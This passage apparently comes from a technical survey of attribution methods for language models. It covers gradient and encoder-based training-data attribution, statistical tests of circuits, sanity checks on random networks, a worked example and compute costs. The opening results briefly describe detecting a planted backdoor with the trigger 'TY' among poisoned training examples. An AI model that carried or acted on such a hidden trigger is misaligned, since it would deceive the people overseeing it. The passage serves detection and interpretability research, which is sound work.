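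| Backdoor with the trigger "TY" | 99.9% | 8.5% |
| Silver has the symbol Na | 93.9% | 39.1% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 92.0% | 33.8% |

RepT took 0.37 hours on the harmful data, while influence functions took about 20. LESS, which compares gradients for a small set of added weights, took 0.56 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model, RepT and LESS each took about five hours, but RepT was far more accurate.

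These results show that RepT can recognise examples of a certain kind, which is easier than measuring influence. Every backdoor example begins with the same trigger, so a keyword search for "TY" would presumably find them too. The planted examples probably caused the behaviour as a group, since the clean models almost never showed it. But a perfect score doesn't show which of the 250 harmful examples mattered most, and Li and colleagues did not retrain without the retrieved examples.

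Joining the vectors can also give a different sign from the gradient inner product, because it adds the two similarities instead of multiplying them. For the pair in the sign example, the joined vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, −1), and their cosine similarity is −0.26, which has the right sign. If the activations were ten times as large, it would be +0.68, although the gradient inner product would still be negative. RepT therefore gets the sign right only if the activations don't outweigh the gradients. In an ablation, using both vectors worked better than using either alone.

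### Encoders trained to imitate gradients

Another way to avoid most of the gradient computation is to predict its results. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradient similarities between a few thousand training examples and queries, then trains a small text encoder so that the cosine similarities of its vectors reproduce the resulting rankings. After that, scoring a new example takes one pass through the encoder. The encoder reads only the text, so the model under study affects the scores only through the rankings used to train the encoder.

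In a test with Qwen3-4B, the Influcoder encoder was 35 times faster than LoGra, a projection method, on the same model. It was 18 times faster than LoGra on a smaller stand-in model and matched the target model's rankings better. Training on 300 examples was enough to beat the smaller stand-ins. Including setup, Influcoder took less total time than LoGra on the 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in after about 25,000 examples.

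Kachler and colleagues also tried two practical tasks with the model Pythia-1B. One was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, and the other was to find the examples that state a given fact. The toxicity score below is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The fact score is the share of matching examples in the top 50.

| Method | Toxicity | Facts | Seconds for toxicity | Seconds for facts |
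|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.349 | – | – |
| RepSim | 0.404 | 0.376 | 230 | 67 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.544 | 0.279 | 126 | 8 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.460 | 126 (+247 setup) | 7 (+462 setup) |
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.499 | 4,801 | 2,607 |

The encoder achieved much of the toxicity score before it learned anything about gradients, but the training clearly helped on both tasks. The training did not carry over to unfamiliar text. An encoder trained on instructions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gradient scores on similar data but only 0.06 on general web pages.

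An encoder that reproduces gradient rankings also reproduces their faults, such as sensitivity to answer format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or JSON. Across eight models, gradients for different tasks in the same format had a noise-corrected cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0. In data that LESS selected to improve results on a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the original pool.

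The gradients may still be right, because practising a format may improve the score on a test that uses it. But someone looking for the source of a model's knowledge could instead get examples that taught it how to format an answer. Kachler and colleagues mention an alternative, AirRep, which trains its encoder on the measured results of thousands of small training runs instead of on gradients.

### How far the methods agree

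Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compare 12 methods of four kinds: gradients, the model's own activations, separate embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and compared the methods in three ways on 1,000 documents per model:

- Representational alignment measures whether documents that are close together in one method's vectors are also close together in another's.
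- Functional alignment is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same query. Despite the name, it does not measure the effects of the chosen examples, and the study did not retrain any models to find them.
- Predictability is how often one method's scores for two documents can predict which of them another method ranks higher.

Gradient methods had similar representations to one another, as did the two embedding models, but only the embedding models also had strongly correlated scores. Agreement between different kinds of method was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. Predictability, for which guessing gives 50%, was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods of the same kind. The only pairs of different kinds above 65% were between shared words and embeddings. These patterns changed little between models.

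A fast search used to shorten the list before applying a gradient method may therefore discard examples that the gradient method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a fast substitute of the same kind as the method it replaces. Kowal and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice, since scores from the methods that use a concept direction correlated more with one another than scores from the two fast methods did with influence functions.

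Two methods' scores can predict each other well even if they disagree about sign, because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative. If one method scores three documents 3, 2 and 1 and another scores them −3, −2 and −1, their rankings are opposite, but each set of scores predicts the other perfectly. Adjusting gradients for the Hessian gave scores that had high predictability but almost no correlation with the unadjusted scores. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the adjustment preserves information about which documents are more relevant. That may be true, but the two methods could still disagree about which documents made the output more likely.

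## Testing whether an attribution is right

Attribution methods often disagree, sometimes about the sign of a contribution, and a plausible attribution may still be wrong. The best check is to use the attribution to predict the result of an experiment, and then run it.

### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction. Name the credited parts, the target and the replacement values, and state how large an effect would count as success.
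2. Intervene on the credited parts. Remove them, and in a separate run keep them and remove everything else.
3. Do the same with equally many random or low-ranked parts, using the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks.
4. Repeat the test on inputs that played no role in choosing the parts.
5. Repeat it with another baseline, such as dataset means instead of counterfactual values.
6. Report the uncertainty. Results may vary between inputs, between random control sets, and between repeated searches for the credited parts.

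The prediction has to come first because there are so many possible units, targets and baselines that some combination will nearly always look impressive. Step 3 is necessary because removing almost any large set of parts harms a network, though random controls can miss damaging combinations that an adversarial search can find. For training examples, step 2 means retraining without the credited examples, and step 3 means retraining without an equal number of random ones.

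The new inputs in step 4 should vary in structure and wording as well as in smaller details. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, took 3,000 prompts for the "Mary and John" task and traced a separate circuit for each one that a model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the two names. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording, and in Gemma 2 2B neither grouping was clear. A circuit found using prompts with one name order may therefore fail on prompts with the other, and an average over both may not describe either circuit accurately. For this reason, *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses some held-out prompts similar to those used to find the circuit and some from a different distribution.

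### Sufficiency and necessity

Parts are sufficient if keeping only them preserves the output, and necessary if removing them destroys it. Neither property implies the other. In the earlier function min(1, h1 + h2), with both units at 1, each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary. In max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), with the same unit values, each unit is necessary but neither is sufficient.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. The three strictest are:

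- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The "Mary and John" circuit and a circuit for completing a range of years with a later year failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the "Mary and John" circuit and about 50% in the year circuit with little effect on how well each circuit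 matched the model.

These circuits were still far better than chance. The "Mary and John" and year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen connections from the rest of the network.

However, the size of the damage depended on the baseline. With counterfactual values, replacing the whole model oddly did less damage than replacing only the "Mary and John" circuit or only the year circuit. This did not happen with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

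A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test keeps. When a circuit is defined as a set of selected connections, many evaluations still keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score in the looser test may therefore depend on connections that were excluded from the circuit as unnecessary.

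### Tests on randomised networks

If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and one with random weights, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, one block at a time, starting from the output. They also compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained on shuffled labels.

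Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map after the network's weights were randomized. The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomized, but its signs no longer matched those of the original map. Its rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which contains the bird. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, can produce similar pictures.

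Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed these tests. Failure on one dataset is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a method in general.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to most of the field. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from random neural networks, obtained with pixel attribution, probes (simple classifiers that read information out of activations),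 sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm. For example, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on random versions of Pythia models. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from the trained models.

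The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis on B random networks as well and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper's experiments cover only probes. In one, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

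If an attribution method does better on a trained network than on a random one, that shows only that its result depends on training. The method can still credit the wrong parts of the trained network.

### When several explanations pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error, how much the explanation varies between samples, and whether other explanations fit equally well.

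More data can't always settle which explanation is right. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If removing a unit sets it to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

A different intervention distinguishes these circuits. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0 because it omits A, and {A} makes the same error when we set B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts both results. We knew which intervention to try here, but in a large network we would have to find it.

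In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that fit equally well, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. In networks trained on simple logical functions, they found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

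Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. In each model, they searched for circuits using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture, three times each, which gave 75 circuits in total. Every circuit beat 100 random ones of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

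All 75 circuits were good by these tests, but they differed. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different ranges. Someone who ran only one search per range might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Testing each circuit on the other word-frequency ranges suggested the opposite. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all ranges and added those found for only one, the additions helped on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The small advantage was no longer statistically significant when they used means instead of counterfactual values. Their tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two rules with different components, which makes the negative result on word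 frequency more convincing.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani, who found that circuits are rarely specific to one task, measured this along with consistency, the extent to which the same parts recur across examples. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary and John" task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

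For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then used 200 other examples to test the effects of removal. The three measures are:

- Reuse is the share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy after removing a matched random set minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
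- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop on that task from removing the other five circuits.

The table gives medians for reuse and means for the other two measures. EAP-IG and RelP are the gradient-based methods that scored the parts.

| Parts and scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
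| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the one model tested, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, but their circuits were about a tenth of the size.

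The credited parts can matter to a task without being specific to it. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These may do general work that every task needs. Addition was a partial exception to the lack of specificity. Removing only the components that were in its circuit and not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

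Low consistency is a particular problem when explaining a single output. On the "Mary and John" task in Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own highest-scoring features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between examples. The circuit for the task would therefore leave out the features that led to "Mary" on a particular prompt.

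### The right output from a different mechanism

Tests of outputs have another weakness when the explanation uses a second model, such as a transcoder. The second model may produce the right outputs in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

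A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. At 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and adds p to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are constants. The original network has no such mechanism. The transcoder gained from memorising p because training rewards sparse activations. One feature can now handle p, which would otherwise need three.

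Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature adds (1, 1, 1), which is correct. Lowering the first input to 0.5 changes the original network's first three outputs to (0.5, 1, 1), but the memorised feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unless other features correct it. An attribution based on this feature would also credit the first input with part of the second output, although the original network does not connect them. Comparing outputs on p could not reveal this mistake.

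Changing one input at a time does reveal it, and Olah's suggested fix uses the same idea. It adds a penalty during training for differences between the two models' Jacobians, the tables of slopes that give each output's response to each input. Computing the full tables would take too much computation, so the penalty compares their effects in random directions:

average over v of ‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖².

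In the toy model this removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some others. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small slopes that an explanation should ignore. He also notes that a transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent, since it replaces only one step of the computation at a time.

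### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has 400 heads and MLP blocks, and a gradient method credits 40 of them with answering questions about capital cities. Before testing, we predict three things:

- Keeping only the 40 parts will preserve at least 80% of the model's accuracy.
- Removing them will cost at least 30 points more than removing 40 random parts of the same types.
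- Removing them will cost at least 20 points more than removing the 40 parts that the same method credits with addition.

We then measure accuracy on 200 new questions about capitals, with two baselines.

| Intervention | Counterfactual values | Mean values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Keep only the 40 credited parts | 84% | 80% |
| Keep only 40 random parts (best of 20 sets) | 3% | 5% |
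| Remove the 40 credited parts | 15% | 22% |
| Remove 40 random parts (average of 20 sets) | 70% | 74% |
| Remove the 40 parts credited with addition | 18% | 24% |

With counterfactual values, the credited parts preserve 84/90, or 93%, of the accuracy. None of the 20 random sets preserves nearly as much, so p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Removing the credited parts lowers accuracy by 55 points more than removing random ones. The first two predictions therefore hold, as they do with mean values.

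The third fails. Removing the credited parts lowers accuracy by 75 points, only 3 more than the 72 points lost by removing the parts credited with addition. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is roughly −4 to 10 points if we treat the two measurements as independent, and even the top of that range is well below the 20 points we predicted. With mean values, the gap is only 2 points.

We can claim that these 40 parts are enough to answer new questions about capitals, and that removing them does much more damage than removing random parts. But the parts credited with addition matter almost as much to these questions, so we can't call the 40 parts the model's circuit for capitals. We also can't claim that they are the only such set until we have repeated the search and compared the results.

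Next, we would separate the parts that the two sets share from those credited only for capitals, and test each group alone. To explain why the model answered "Paris" on one prompt, we would also have to repeat the interventions on that prompt, measuring a target such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

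## What the methods cost

Testing an attribution often takes many more runs than producing one, so cost limits how much evidence researchers can gather. Some methods need the same amount of work for every question. Others need a large investment first, such as training a transcoder, and little work per question after that. Let F be the one-off cost, c the cost per question afterwards, and c′ the cost per question of a method with no one-off cost. The investment pays off after

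n = F/(c′ − c)

questions, or never if c is at least as large as c′.

The arithmetic below uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP block of 14,336 neurons.

### Explaining one prompt

Patching every head and MLP block takes 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056 forward passes, and patching every MLP neuron takes 32 × 14,336 = 458,752. A gradient estimate for all of them takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this is equivalent to about four forward passes. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes, plus one forward pass on the counterfactual prompt, which is equivalent to about 31 forward passes.

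A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 trillion for a prompt of 100 tokens. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, performs about 500 trillion operations per second at the 50% efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. The table uses that speed.

| Method | Equivalent forward passes | One prompt | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 4 | 0.01 seconds | 13 seconds |
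| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 31 | 0.1 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Patching heads and MLP blocks | 1,056 | 3.4 seconds | 56 minutes |
| Patching MLP neurons | 458,752 | 24 minutes | 408 hours |

Real runs are slower, especially with short prompts that leave much of the GPU idle. Patching can reuse the outputs of the layers before the patched unit, which saves about half the computation on average. Even with these differences, patching heads is still practical, but patching every neuron on many prompts usually isn't.

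The gap widens for finer-grained analyses. Patching each head and block separately at each of 100 tokens takes 105,600 passes, while the gradient estimate already covers every position. Testing every pair of heads and blocks for redundancy takes 557,040 passes, more than patching every neuron once. However, patching needs less memory, because a forward pass can discard activations as it goes, while a backward pass needs stored activations from all the layers it goes through.

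### Ranking units for a whole task

Circuit searches average over many prompts. The table shows how many backward passes Arora and colleagues used per task to rank heads and MLP blocks on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

| Method | Examples | Backward passes per example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference times gradient, RelP or AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 100–1,000 | 5 | 500–5,000 |
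| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 100–1,000 | 10 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 100–1,000 | 30 | 3,000–30,000 |
| Older mask methods, one penalty strength | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 1 | 500 |

The older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution to cover the whole range of circuit sizes. To rank connections, Matryoshka Attribution used 5,000 backward passes, while UGS, another mask method, needed 7,200 to 114,000 training sequences.

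At the speed assumed above, even 30,000 forward and backward passes through the 8-billion-parameter model on 100-token prompts would take only about five minutes. Someone studying a few tasks can therefore choose among these methods by accuracy instead of running time.

Attributing a behaviour to weight changes takes more work if the model's answers have to be scored. Arora and colleagues looked for the changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Their method used 9,600 backward passes, one for each answer that the model generated and a second model scored. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals, with little loss of ability on most tests. One fine-tuning method they compared with theirs used 14,400 backward passes.

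### Transcoders and weight decompositions

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the second row implies a transcoder with about 380 billion weights, roughly 40 times as many as the model it explains. Most of these weights are in output vectors, because each feature has a separate output vector for every later layer. A set of single-layer transcoders with the same number of features would be much smaller. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well with the same training compute, because they needed fewer features. They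 add that software that skips inactive features could greatly reduce the compute needed.

After training, the compute needed to build an attribution graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, since each one needs a backward pass. A hundred active features at each of 100 tokens require 10,000 backward passes, which should take about a minute on one H100. Researchers can reduce the number of passes by starting from the output, following the most influential features first and stopping early.

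Assume the transcoder for the 8-billion-parameter model takes 3,844 hours to train, like the one for Gemma 2 9B. Each graph takes about 23 minutes less than patching every neuron, so the savings make up for the training time after roughly 10,000 prompts. Training a transcoder never saves time compared with gradient scores for neurons, because each graph takes longer to produce than the gradient estimate. The reason to train one must therefore be that its features give a clearer explanation. No training is needed if someone has already published a suitable transcoder.

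Decomposing weights also requires a long training run. Bushnaq and colleagues worked with a model of 67 million parameters and left larger ones to future work. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using 36,864 components and 2 billion training tokens for each. One forward and backward pass over those tokens takes about 53 H100 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adversarial parameter decomposition needs several passes per batch, one for the random masks and one for each step of the adversarial search, so the total is probably at least hundreds of H100 hours.

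Once complete, the decomposition can list the important parts for any prompt with little compute. But to explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues learned a new set of importances, which requires a small optimisation for each question. If all the questions concern one kind of text, a targeted decomposition takes much less compute than a general one.

Virtual weights need no training, but there are many of them. The 8-billion-parameter model has about 102 billion direct connections between MLP neurons in different layers, which would take 204 GB to store at 16 bits each. This count excludes every path through an attention head.

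### Storing a gradient for every training example

A full gradient has one entry per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing each entry in 16 bits takes 16 GB per training example, or 16 petabytes for a million examples.

One way to save space without losing information is to store the vectors that make up the gradient. For a matrix with N_i inputs and N_o outputs, Liu and colleagues store the input activations and output gradients at each of T tokens. This takes T(N_i + N_o) numbers instead of N_i·N_o, so it saves space when

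T < N_i·N_o/(N_i + N_o).

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the vectors take less space than the gradient if there are fewer than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, they take a quarter of the space.

Projection saves far more storage. The model has seven large matrices per layer, or 224 in total. If we project each one's gradient to 64 by 64 values, each example takes 224 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1.8 MB. Reddy and colleagues reduce this further by projecting to 32 by 32 values and approximating the result with a rank-one matrix, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. They also use only the last four layers. In their tests, two layers gave noticeably worse results, while six or eight gave little improvement over four.

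| Stored for each example | Size | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 16 GB | 16 PB |
| Activations and output gradients at 512 tokens | 2.7 GB | 2.7 PB |
| Gradients projected to 64 by 64 | 1.8 MB | 1.8 TB |
| Rank-one approximations, all layers | 29 KB | 29 GB |
| Rank-one approximations, last four layers | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| One activation vector with 4,096 entries | 8 KB | 8 GB |

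The last row is for a search by activation similarity, which takes more space than the smallest gradient representation, so activation methods mainly save computation. Even with a backward pass, Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s, partly because the pass stops after four layers.

### Measured speed and memory

Liu and colleagues measured their library, dattri-LLM, on Qwen models of increasing size, using sequences of 512 tokens and gradients projected to 64 by 64. The table gives their results for EK-FAC. They measured speed on four H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, using the largest batches that fit. They measured memory use with a batch of one, using one GPU for models up to 32 billion parameters and all four for the two largest models. The last column assumes the same speed for a million sequences.

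| Parameters | Sequences per second | Memory | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 2.4 GB | 49 minutes |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 28.5 GB | 3.3 hours |
| 14 billion | 38.6 | 55.4 GB | 7.2 hours |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 122 GB | 17 hours |
| 72 billion | 7.2 | 324 GB | 39 hours |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 476 GB | 50 hours |

Correcting for curvature took little extra compute at the largest size, where comparing plain gradients ran at 6.9 sequences per second. The implementation mattered much more. Another library, Bergson, needed about 440 GB for EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model, largely because it kept the curvature matrices at full size.

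These speeds are practical for fine-tuning data but not for most pretraining data. Chang and colleagues' model was trained on 365 million web passages. If each had 512 tokens, one pass over them at the speed of the 7-billion-parameter model would take 50 days on four H200s, and storing 1.8 MB per passage would take 670 TB.

The number of queries matters most for this kind of attribution, because one sweep through the data can serve many queries. On a smaller model, Pythia-410M, dattri-LLM took 58 seconds to score 1,024 sequences with projected EK-FAC for one query and 59 seconds for 16. For later queries, stored gradients avoid another sweep. Comparing a new query with a million stored gradients takes about as many operations as one forward pass on a 100-token prompt. Reading the 1.8 TB of gradients takes longer, about three minutes at 10 GB per second. Storing the gradients saves time from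 the second query onwards, as long as the queries concern the same checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues timed methods that follow the training run, alongside EK-FAC and TrackStar, in their comparison with retraining. They used one B200, a newer GPU with 183 GB of memory. The table gives the time for all 64 queries, excluding training. A dash again means the method exceeded the memory or disk limit.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
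|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, all weights | 1,137 s | – | – |
| AdamW formula, sample of weights | 28 s | 103 s | 170 s |
| MAGIC | 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 846 s | 28,026 s | – |
| EK-FAC, full size | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, projected | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
| TrackStar | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |

Slower methods were not always more accurate. On Qwen, SOURCE took almost eight hours and was less accurate than EK-FAC, which took under eight minutes. On OLMo, the sampled AdamW formula was faster and more accurate than full-size EK-FAC. Projection made EK-FAC 27 times faster on OLMo but lowered its correlation with retraining from 0.40 to 0.30.

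The AdamW formula also needs gradients and optimiser states from the training run, so someone who has only the final weights can't use it. MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query for a run of just 16 training steps. It works backwards through the whole run for each query, so every query on a long run would take a lot of compute.

### Costs by question

The table summarises what each method requires for the 8-billion-parameter model. Every method needs the weights, so the second column lists only what else is needed. Each pass processes one prompt or one training example.

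| Question | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could this neuron affect directly? | Nothing else | None | One matrix product per later layer |
| Which heads and MLP blocks mattered on this prompt? | Activations | None | 1,056 forward passes |
| Which neurons mattered on this prompt? | Activations and gradients | None | Equivalent of 4 forward passes, or 31 with integrated gradients |
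| Which learned features led to this output? | Activations, gradients and general text | About 3,800 H100 hours, unless a transcoder exists | One backward pass per active feature |
| Which parts of the weights did this output need? | Activations, gradients and general text | Probably hundreds of H100 hours or more | A small optimisation |
| Which units does this task depend on? | Activations, gradients and prompt pairs | None | 100 to 30,000 backward passes |
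| Does this prompt trigger something fine-tuning added? | Activations, base checkpoint and ordinary conversations | About 50,000 forward passes | One forward pass |
| Which weight changes caused this behaviour? | Gradients, base checkpoint and a way to score answers | None | About 9,600 backward passes, plus generating and scoring the answers |
| Which training examples resemble this output? | Activations and training data | One forward pass per example; 8 GB per million | One forward pass and a search |
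| Which training examples influenced this output? | Gradients and training data | One forward and backward pass per example; 1.8 TB per million | One forward and backward pass and a search |
| How would this training run have differed without one example? | Training data, its order and all training settings | None | One repeat of the training run |
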